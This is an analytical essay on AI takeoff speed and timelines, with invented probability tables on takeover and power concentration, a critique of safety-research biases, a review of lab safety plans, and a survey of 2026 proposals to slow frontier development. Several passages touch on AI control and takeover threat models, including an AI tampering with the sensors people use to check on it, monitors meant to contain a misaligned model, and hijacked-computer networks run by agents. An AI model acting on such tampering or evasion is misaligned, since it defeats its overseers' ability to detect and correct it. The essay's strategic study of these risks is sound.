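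Two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying four probabilities for each date. The first is the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, defined as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. The second is the chance of avoiding other catastrophes, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic. The third is the chance that enough people with good values have power. The fourth is the chance that these people avoid settling on bad ideas and strike beneficial bargains with people who hold other values. Each estimate assumes that the earlier problems have been avoided.

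| Mia's estimate / Will's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |
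| Product of the four entries | 0.210 / 0.044 | 0.275 / 0.068 | 0.157 / 0.042 |

Both researchers rate 2035 highest. Mia's estimate of the future's value for 2027 is four or five times Will's, mainly because he is much more pessimistic about values, but that difference cancels out when each compares dates. The published 2035 figure is higher than the 2027 one by 29 percent for Mia and 54 percent for Will, which are the thresholds mentioned earlier. A project that could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 case to be worth as much on Mia's figures, or 1.5 on Will's.

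Mia's figure for 2045 contains an arithmetic error. Her four entries, 75, 95, 55 and 40 percent, multiply to 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. Correcting the error reduces 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93 percent to about 75 percent. The error exaggerates how much is lost in the latest scenario, but it doesn't change her ranking of 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 last, or either threshold for choosing between 2027 and 2035. Will's entries for 2045 also multiply to slightly less than the note gives, but the difference is trivial.

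The value peaks in the middle because the risk of a coup in a dominant United States falls with later dates, while the risk from Chinese dominance rises. In the 2027 case, Mia gives the United States an 85 percent chance of a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), with a 22 percent chance that a small group then seizes power in a coup. She gives China a 10 percent chance of such an advantage, with about a 50 percent chance of extreme concentration of power if it gets one. Together these add up to a risk of about 24 percent, which leaves a value of 76. By 2045, the coup risk in a dominant United States has fallen to 7 percent, but China's chance of dominance has risen to 50 percent, which accounts for 25 percentage points of risk by itself.

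This peak comes from how much people gain by avoiding takeover, whereas the S-curve's peak comes from how easily work changes their chance of avoiding it. Forethought thinks takeover risk is probably easier to reduce in shorter timelines, because the risk is larger and fewer other people will be working on it. But longer timelines let the field grow. The effective altruism community, which provided much of AI safety's early support, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six.

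Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. It favors the early end of that range for people who can start at once and the later end for funders. The researchers did not quantify the reductions in risk. Before making their estimates, they expected the future to be most valuable if timelines were long. They changed their minds largely because they had underrated how much more influence China might have by then, so a single consideration can substantially change a ranking like this one.

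### What the note implies about takeoff speed

Forethought links longer timelines to slower takeoff for two reasons. First, AI will probably automate the faster feedback loops before the slower ones, so an early intelligence explosion is likely to be driven by software and a late one by chip production. Second, if each improvement in AI takes a lot of time and money, AGI will arrive later and progress after that will also be slower.

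The 2027 scenario therefore resembles a fast takeoff, and the later ones resemble slower takeoffs. But a planner choosing between takeoff speeds may already have a view about when takeoff will begin. If takeoff begins in 2028, the world will have done the same science and trained the same researchers by then, whether takeoff lasts three months or three years. China's chance of leading will also be the same at the start. Most of the difference between the note's scenarios comes from the years before takeoff, so the 29 and 54 percent thresholds do not apply directly to that choice.

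Coup risk is one part that does carry over. Mia lowers it from 22 percent in the 2027 case to 10 percent in the 2035 case, partly because a slower takeoff gives people more protection against a coup. If only coup risk changed in her 2027 estimate, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would rise from about 76 to 86.5 percent, and the future would be worth about 13 percent more. In the invented example, this would raise the intermediate takeoff's lead over the fast one from 5 to about 19 percent. Changing the chance of success in a fast takeoff from 5 to 10 percent has a much larger effect.

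A slower takeoff could also make the future less valuable. If engineered pandemics and war are especially likely in the years just before superintelligence, a longer takeoff means more years at risk. A takeoff that depends on building factories might also favor China, since it may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production quickly.

War may be most likely at intermediate speeds. Mia suggests that in a very fast takeoff one country might become dominant before its rival realized it had a reason to fight, while a very slow one would leave more time for treaties. A takeoff of two or three years might leave enough time to start a war but not enough to negotiate a settlement. A higher risk of war would lower the value of avoiding AI takeover at those speeds, since a war might ruin the future anyway, but raise the value of work to prevent that war.

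The note's argument about the safety of current AI is harder to apply to takeoff speed. Today's models learn a lot about human values from text, so AI that arrives soon and is built in the same way might be unusually easy to align. Forethought counts this as a point in favor of short timelines, though it still expects takeover risk to be lower in longer ones. The argument would favor fast takeoff only if language models caused the takeoff. In Byrnes's scenario, a sudden takeoff comes from a brain-like system that doesn't learn by imitating people, so that system would lack this advantage.

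### Work on what happens if people avoid takeover

The S-curve argument concerns only takeover risk. Trajectory impact depends on how likely people are to avoid takeover, because better institutions are of little use if AI has already seized control. With the invented chances of avoiding takeover (5 percent in a fast takeoff, 50 percent in an intermediate one and 95 percent in a slow one), the same improvement in the future has 19 times as much expected value in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, and almost twice as much as in an intermediate one. Its expected value keeps rising as takeoff gets slower, rather than peaking at intermediate speeds.

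Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about timelines. It tentatively recommends that people working on trajectory impact focus on scenarios in which full automation is more than ten years away. It expects lower takeover risk in those scenarios because people will have more knowledge and resources and, in a slower takeoff, can use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. It cannot tell whether a given effort would improve the future more or less there. Another decade of research may reveal better opportunities, but the AI safety community, which has close ties to today's leading companies, would probably have less influence if a government or Chinese project were leading by then.

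Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that society could lock in its values under slow AI growth too, and that the chances of success and of avoiding accidental harm may be higher there. He concludes only that there are good reasons to question a strong focus on fast-growth scenarios, not that slow-growth scenarios are the better focus.

If returns are logarithmic, a slow takeoff loses its advantage over an intermediate one once it leads others to do more than 1.9 times as much work on the same problem. That might easily happen with preventing engineered pandemics, since nearly everyone wants to prevent them, but it might not happen with protecting open debate about what values AI should serve, because few companies or governments would gain from paying for it. People who work on problems like protecting open debate therefore have more reason to prepare for a slow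 takeoff than people who work on preventing AI takeover.

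## Checking whether ease of study has biased the choice

Much of the work that suits a slower takeoff consists of experiments on present AI systems, which researchers can run quickly, publish and cite in grant applications. Those preparing for a sudden leap to superhuman AI have no superhuman system to experiment on, and may have little to show after a year. Researchers could therefore start assuming a slower takeoff because it suits their methods, and then come to think it more likely than the evidence justifies.

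This kind of mistake is usually called the streetlight effect, after a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth begins *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the joke and argues that most AI safety researchers and activists work on easy problems and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. His essay is about easy and hard problems, so applying his argument to takeoff speed is an inference.

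### How easy problems crowd out hard ones

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, with similar training. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon has some small but tangible results, so he keeps working on it and his funders keep supporting him. His results are easy to see, but their effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure. If this happens across a field, most of its researchers end up working on problems like Bob's, even though no one decided that those problems matter most.

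Wentworth grants that selection would have this effect even if the easy problems were the right ones. Evidence of selection therefore doesn't by itself show that the choice was a mistake.

Wentworth also uses an invented story to describe how a company might choose its view of the risk. A chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to AGI but needs a safety strategy. He consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views might just about permit racing. Sam adopts Paul's view, but the version that spreads through his company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes. The names recall Yudkowsky and Christiano, who also disagreed about takeoff speed, but Wentworth offers no evidence that any company chose its view this way.

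Selection doesn't explain why individual newcomers avoid hard problems, so Wentworth adds a third researcher, Carol. While studying the same problem as Alice, she realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect that anything was wrong, and iterative design would fail. She wonders for a few seconds whether people could manage without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. If asked, she might say that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problems. More often, Wentworth thinks, she never considers the question because the people around her treat her work as useful.

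Assuming a slower takeoff could serve Carol in the same way, since it gives near-term AI time to solve the problems she hasn't. The assumption may be true, but she would find it comforting even if it were false.

### What an experiment on present systems assumes

If ease of study biases people's views, it should push them toward expecting smooth progress more than toward expecting a long takeoff. A sudden jump could make experiments on current models useless, but researchers could still use the results in a short, smooth takeoff.

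Other projects need a long takeoff. A plan to study each new generation of AI for six months before anyone builds the next one depends on both smooth progress and plenty of time. A plan to recruit researchers once takeoff begins needs time but not smooth progress. A theory of how to align any intelligent system might need neither, although researchers would have to finish it before a fast takeoff began. Calling all experimental work "slow-takeoff work" would therefore exaggerate how much of the field depends on having years to respond.

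### What AI companies' plans assume

In Google DeepMind's 2025 technical safety paper, Shah and colleagues are unusually explicit about their assumptions. They rely on approximate continuity to decide how far ahead to plan, so they prepare for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later.

They also give evidence for continuity. A search through the history of technology found several jumps worth more than a century of progress at earlier rates, but they were rare. Average scores across many AI tests have also been fairly predictable. One study forecast the scores after a tenfold increase in computing power to within 20 percentage points. Another forecast the average error on 17 tasks to within 1 point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. On individual tasks, Shah and colleagues found only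 a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step. The two they describe involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in computing power.

This is reasonable evidence against a huge jump from ordinary increases in scale, but an error of 20 points leaves room for surprises. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that a sudden change in a score can disappear under a different measure, but the original measure may be the one that matters in practice. For example, users care whether a program works, not how close a failed program came to working.

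The plan can tolerate jumps that are rare, affect only a narrow ability, and don't take a model from incapable to reliable in a single step. If surprises were larger or more frequent, developers would need wider safety margins. They could respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but Shah and colleagues call this expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy. They say that if unpredictable jumps became large or frequent enough, protecting against them would be economically infeasible.

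Convenience played some part in their assumptions. They focus on the current way of building AI partly because they think nobody could develop an effective strategy without a basic model of how AI will be built. They say this openly, and they argue at length that the current approach will probably continue anyway.

In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Mowshowitz praises DeepMind for stating its assumptions but calls the assumption of continuity "scary as all hell." He thinks DeepMind can plan mostly for smooth progress but also needs some plan for a sudden jump. At a minimum, it would need to know in advance who could raise the alarm if an experiment produced one, and what would happen next. He wants firm commitments beforehand because there would be little time and strong pressure not to stop.

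OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI systems would suddenly become able to change the world. If that were right, it says, the only thing to do would be to practice for it by treating present systems with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it initially withheld its GPT-2 language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it releases each one partly to learn how to make the next one safe.

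That is close to what Wentworth's story would predict, since the new view also lets the company sell its products. But a company that had simply learned from several years of fairly smooth progress would have made the same change, so the change is weak evidence of bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, complained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) that the word "continuous" doesn't make clear how fast OpenAI expects progress to be.

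OpenAI's main answer is to slow down if learning from each release stops being safe enough. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself. In another essay, OpenAI promises to stop scaling on its own if necessary. The training pauses of 2026 show that it will sometimes accept a delay, but they came after its models had caused trouble, and stopping might be too late after a large enough jump in capability.

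According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), the formal safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI share a basic approach. The companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities during development and to add safeguards if they find any. This approach works poorly if a model passes one test and is far too capable for the safeguards by the next. Judging by how they work, the policies seem to assume that no such jump will occur between tests.

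MIRI compares the task to crossing a minefield in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). Most company policies are designed to avoid detectable mines, and some companies research ways to detect more, but MIRI found almost no provision for mines that nobody can detect yet. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests that governments could require companies to have different plans for different takeoff speeds. A company would then have to say what it would do if a step in its main plan failed.

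### How strong the evidence of bias is

Published plans show what companies assume but not why. Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety papers by the takeoff speed they assume. Someone could make one by asking several readers whether each result in a sample of papers would still be useful after a large jump in ability, and whether it would still be useful if takeoff lasted two months. Even if most papers depended on smooth progress, that would not show that researchers were biased, because smooth progress may be more likely and experiments may be the best response to it.

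*Continuity Assumptions* argues that intuitions about whether the world is continuous are among the few main factors behind disagreements about AI safety. These intuitions and researchers' choices of method probably influence each other. Researchers who expect smooth progress have good reason to choose experiments, but doing experiments may also lead people to expect smooth progress. Separating the two effects would require surveying researchers about takeoff before they choose a method and again a few years later.

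Some prominent researchers, including Shah and Christiano, now take very rapid progress more seriously than they used to, even though it is harder to study. This would be surprising if ease of study strongly influenced people's views.

Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* doesn't settle how common the problem is either. He assumes that most of the field chooses problems because they are easy to study, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. One reviewer, commenting below the essay, says Wentworth gets several easily checked facts wrong, including the technical background of people in MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Their background matters because Wentworth blames the field's problems largely on recruiting ordinary science and engineering students through effective altruism clubs. He would prefer people with roughly the skills of a physicist who has finished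 a doctorate. The reviewer's objection weakens that diagnosis, but selection could still favor easy problems even among researchers with excellent training.

The same reviewer says much of what Wentworth criticizes is sound prioritization by tractability, though they agree that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thinks researchers with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity instead of always aiming at the final problem.

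The reply about tractability is partly right. Tractability is part of leverage, so a researcher who would achieve three times as much in a slower takeoff has a good reason to prepare for one. But an easy experiment counts as tractable here only if it reduces the risk, and a steady supply of publishable results doesn't show that it does. The ease of the work is also not evidence that a slower takeoff is likely. A researcher who assigns a slower takeoff a higher probability because it is easier to study counts the same advantage twice, which is one way to end up with the comfortable improbabilities that Yudkowsky warned about.

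To see when this would matter, suppose a team can either run experiments or make emergency preparations. The experiments would lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points in a slower takeoff and 0.05 in a fast one. The preparations would lower it by 0.1 points in a slower takeoff and 0.4 in a fast one.

| Probability of a slower takeoff | Value of experiments | Value of emergency preparations |
|---|---|---|
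| 60% | 0.20 points | 0.22 points |
| 80% | 0.25 points | 0.16 points |

The two options are equally good when the probability of a slower takeoff is about 64 percent. If the evidence supports 60 percent but working with experiments has led the team to say 80, the team will make the wrong choice, though the loss is only 0.02 points. If the evidence supported 70 percent, the same exaggeration would not change the choice.

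### A bias toward fast takeoff

Ease of study can also favor fast scenarios. One observer remarked in 2014 that the field was focused on fast takeoff. Researchers at the time had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so theory was the easiest work to do, and theorists could study a sudden intelligence explosion without waiting for data. This may have biased the field toward fast takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* discusses the later shift from arguments about a single AI that improves itself extremely quickly to more moderate scenarios. It describes the shift as a loss of confidence on one specific point rather than a complete change in the field's basic assumptions.

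Fast takeoff also has some appeal because it makes a simpler and more dramatic story than a decade of gradual change. It can make a small group's work look more important, since few other people would have time to help. A scenario in which experiments are useless may also be convenient for an independent researcher without access to a company's models. None of these motives makes fast takeoff less likely, but a funder who questions the assumptions of experimental teams should question those of theoretical teams in the same way.

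### A check for a single project

A planner doesn't need to know how biased the field is in order to examine one project. Three questions will reveal most of what matters:

1. How long does the project assume takeoff will last, and does it also need progress to be smooth?
2. What would still be useful if those assumptions were wrong?
3. Did the team adopt the assumptions before or after it chose its method?

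For a project based on a mathematical model, the team can answer the second question by rerunning the model with a different takeoff speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares ways of pacing AI development and assumes that getting from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months at full speed. When this was changed to 36 months, all but one of the main comparisons came out the same way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) asks whether companies should take the computing power for safety research from customers or from other research. A 36-month takeoff didn't change the answer, and the threshold at which the answer would switch moved only slightly, from 63.5 to 60.9 percent.

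These checks are useful but cover a narrow range. Both 18 and 36 months are intermediate takeoffs, while the forecasts behind the second paper have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. That paper also adjusts its model to give both takeoffs a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so it doesn't test how the answer would change if more time made takeoff safer.

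DeepMind's plan is a good example for the full check because one of its authors has described how the team arrived at its assumptions. On the first question, the plan allows for a takeoff of any length but requires progress to be smooth relative to computing power and research effort.

Which parts of the plan would still work depends on how the assumption failed. In a takeoff that was smooth but faster than people could follow, the tests would still be informative, but DeepMind's staff could not respond to them in time. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), the podcast host Daniel Filan raised this problem with Albanie, who worked mainly on the paper's section about assumptions. Filan described a case where researchers needed new safeguards every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work at that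 pace. If the company could not be confident enough in the result, it would have to stop. The plan therefore works in a fast takeoff only if AI can do trustworthy safety research or the company actually stops.

Monitoring and limits on what a model can access might still help after a large jump, since DeepMind designs them to contain a model that is already misaligned. But developers would have built them for much weaker systems. If a new kind of AI replaced current models, as Byrnes expects, many of the plans would no longer fit, and Shah and colleagues say they would need to fundamentally rethink their approach. If progress stalled instead, much of the research would no longer be relevant, but there would also be much less danger.

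On the third question, Albanie told Filan that some of the assumptions had been implicit in how the team approached research. Writing the paper made the team ask what evidence supported them and when it should abandon them. So at least part of the method seems to have come before the explicit case for continuity. That is a reason to examine the case more closely, though someone with no stake in DeepMind's methods could make most of it too. A funder could reasonably support the plan's experiments on this evidence, but should also ask for a written procedure for a sudden jump in capabilities, naming who can halt a training run and what evidence they would need to restart it.

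## Counting the effect of work on takeoff speed itself

A funder who asks a company to name who can halt a training run is already trying to influence takeoff speed. The formula for comparing scenarios, however, treats the probability of each speed as fixed. That approximation is good enough for a small team looking for hidden faults in models, but not for a company that decides how soon its newest model may help build the next one, or for a government that can overrule the company.

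This is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that technical researchers could assume a fast takeoff, but that people choosing a strategic direction should not. They advised anyone with a chance to influence events to push for a slower takeoff, and were unsure whether the AI safety community gave this enough weight.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that people should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI, which copies the structure of the brain. Safety researchers had argued against building it because people would find it hard to understand and control. That is a good reason to avoid it if a fast takeoff is coming anyway. But its opaque workings might also make it harder for the AI to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

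Safety researchers also worried about publicity. They wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to warn people, but describing its power could encourage someone to try it. Companies now advertise their progress toward it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's claim that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI's chief scientist was hoping for a slowdown at the time. Nobody knows how much the early warnings contributed to this progress, since companies had commercial reasons to automate research anyway. Publicity can also slow progress, because people rarely ask for limits on a technology they haven't heard of.

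### Adding the shift in probability

Including this effect takes a second term:

value of a unit of work = sum over scenarios of (probability × leverage) + sum over scenarios of (change in probability × value of the outcome)

With only two scenarios, the second term is the probability moved from fast to slower takeoff multiplied by the difference between their outcomes. In the first invented example, the risk of catastrophe was 60 percent in a fast takeoff and 10 percent in a slower one, so moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slower takeoff lowers total risk by 0.5 points. The team could lower total risk by 0.16 points by spending a year preparing for a slower takeoff, or achieve the same reduction by moving 0.32 points of probability.

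The shift can also be negative. If the team's research produced a training method that sped up automated AI research and moved 0.32 points toward fast takeoff, the year's work would do no good on balance.

Changing the probability of a fast takeoff by a third of a percentage point is harder than it may sound, because a six-person team can rarely change the speed of takeoff directly and has to change a decision by someone who can. Suppose a law would cut the probability of a fast takeoff from 20 percent to 12. To lower that probability by 0.32 points, the team would have to raise the law's chance of taking effect by 4 percentage points. Lowering it by a full point would require raising the law's chance by 12.5 points. A few well-connected teams might manage 4 points, but at most 25 teams could each add that much to the chances of the same law.

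The decision also has to bind whoever would otherwise go fastest. If one company slows down and a rival is two months behind, the fast takeoff may happen at the rival two months later.

A takeoff that people deliberately slowed might be more dangerous than one that was always going to be slow, because people would still know how to go faster and competitors would have a reason to cheat. If the risk in a deliberately slowed takeoff were 40 percent instead of 10, moving one percentage point of probability from fast takeoff to slow would lower total risk by 0.2 points, and the team would need to move 0.8 points to match its technical work.

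Small technical teams probably have the most influence when decision-makers lack evidence or tools. METR's small team, for instance, changed several forecasters' expectations with its assessment of Anthropic. A team might also develop a reliable way to check whether a company is using a new model for research. Any agreement to slow that research would need such a check.

### Trading time now for time during takeoff

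Some people think building AGI sooner would make takeoff slower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many people at the company considered short timelines and slow takeoff the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the best case its two authors could make for that view, though neither fully accepts it.

They grant that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be safer still, but they claim that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. When they wrote, only a handful of companies were building the most capable AI. All were Western, and most said they took the risks seriously. These companies could probably reach agreement more easily than a larger group that included Chinese companies. Training also needed so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it, though that might not last.

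The other reason is compute overhang, meaning that the world has many more chips than developers are using to train AI. Someone who suddenly used them all could produce a large jump in AI ability. A ban on large training runs could make the overhang worse, because factories would keep making chips while training runs stopped growing. The leading company might therefore do better to use the available chips now so that later progress is more gradual, even though AGI would arrive earlier.

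This trade makes sense only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. The essay argues that it is, because researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and governments would have something to respond to. One reader guessed that a pause gains six months before takeoff but loses three months during it. If so, a pause helps only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months beforehand. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. If both were right, the three months lost would be worth 30 months of research time before takeoff, compared with the six gained.

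The most serious objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Companies have more control over when AGI arrives than over how fast takeoff is afterward. If takeoff speed depends mainly on the technology, a company that hurries toward AGI shortens the time before it arrives and may not get a slower takeoff in return.

Chip production isn't fixed either. It depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few of those countries could slow it for everyone. A pause that covered chip production as well as training would create a much smaller overhang. AI companies are also buying chips as fast as they can, which enlarges the stock that automated researchers could later use.

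One reader defended speeding up AI development with an example of two equally likely worlds. In the first, alignment is hard and the technology allows a fast takeoff, so acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1 percent to 0. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it. The gain comes from the jump from 5 to 50 percent, for which the reader offered no evidence.

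Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks time is worth more once AI is powerful, but he concludes that companies should now slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls present models an almost endless source of insight, and thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the period worth lengthening, according to the earlier argument, has already begun, and hurrying would only shorten it.

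### Proposals to slow the frontier in 2026

Employees of AI companies made the first large public appeal. On July 28, 1,134 of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 names, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorses the request and notes that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many people building AI think it may soon be necessary to slow down, but no company can do so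 alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

The US government had already held back individual models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). So the government can act within weeks, at least on releases.

Amodei's essay followed in September. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps:

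1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, which would not slow development by itself but would let others verify a promise to slow down. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but then said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

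Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The United States and China did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help them trust each other enough for a later agreement.

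Companies would also need to agree on what to limit. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but notes that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first main phase of training, and that scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, most of which came from later phases of training and from reasoning models.

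On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI both published more detailed proposals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. They would also have to assess risks before training, and the government could block unsafe models.

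Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, which Amodei says may get longer. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work is not far enough along, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

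In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, in order to preserve human control. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Such limits would lengthen the last part of takeoff, when AI far surpasses people and extra time may be most valuable. But OpenAI has not yet said where the limits would be.

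Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He hopes Anthropic can lead other companies to adopt better practices by setting an example, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade, because Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to race while its own practices remain inadequate. On his view, Anthropic's strategy makes fast takeoff more likely.

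### Whether the likely speed has changed

Most of what companies have done so far would not slow a takeoff much. A company that holds back a release can still use the model for research. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic came from unreleased models. A company could therefore follow Musk's suggestion and withhold every new ability from the public, and it could still go through a fast takeoff.

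Delaying pretraining slows research at one company for a time. If takeoff has not begun, though, a six-week delay mostly postpones its start, which changes timelines more than takeoff speed.

The waiting period acts on the research loop itself, and its effect depends on its length. Suppose a takeoff would last three months and pass through ten generations of AI, and that each generation has to wait before it can work on the next:

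| Wait for each generation | Most it could add | Total length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 months |
| 14 days | About 5 months | About 8 months |
| 60 days | About 20 months | About 23 months |
| 90 days | About 30 months | About 33 months |

This takeoff would still be fast under Anthropic's current rule, but it would be intermediate if every company adopted the wait that Amodei recommends. The waits would slow takeoff less than this suggests, because older models could keep doing research during them. A company might also train fewer generations with bigger differences between them. It would then spend less time waiting, but progress would be less smooth and developers would learn less about each generation from tests on the one before.

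A legal waiting period would also need to define what a new model may not do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. If the law bars a model from designing training methods but lets it fix bugs in the training code, much of the acceleration might continue. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much, because Anthropic redacted parts of the METR assessment.

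None of the 2026 proposals has yet clearly changed the likely speed of takeoff. Anthropic was still accelerating when METR finished its assessment in October, weeks after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The 14-day wait is too new to have shown any effect, and no other company has announced a similar wait.

A law could do more. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* considers one more likely once Democrats control Congress, but Trump could veto it. If a law like the one in the earlier example has a 10 percent chance of taking effect before takeoff, it lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from 20 percent to 19.2 percent. That change is small given how uncertain the forecast is, but under the invented risks it would reduce total risk by 0.4 points, more than twice the reduction from the team's year of technical work.

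Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. They could compare how fast the company's internal models improve before and after the 14-day waiting period begins. If the rate barely changed, this would suggest that 14 days is too short or that older models can do most of the same research.

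## Dividing people and money across scenarios

So far we have compared scenarios by how much good one more unit of work would do in each. A whole field has many units to allocate, and each one added to a scenario lowers the value of the next, so the best scenario for the first researcher to work on may be a poor choice for the hundredth.

### A worked allocation

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the AI safety field has 100 units of work to divide among three scenarios, and returns are logarithmic. Companies, governments and everyone else will do 20 units in a fast takeoff, 100 in an intermediate one and 1,000 in a slow one. Each scenario's weight is its probability multiplied by its tractability, which is how much doubling the total work would help. Tractability is lower for slow takeoff, perhaps because people would probably avoid catastrophe there anyway.

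value of one more unit = weight / (others' work + the field's work)

| | Fast | Intermediate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability × tractability | 0.2 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Others' work, in units | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Value of the field's first unit | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.00015 |
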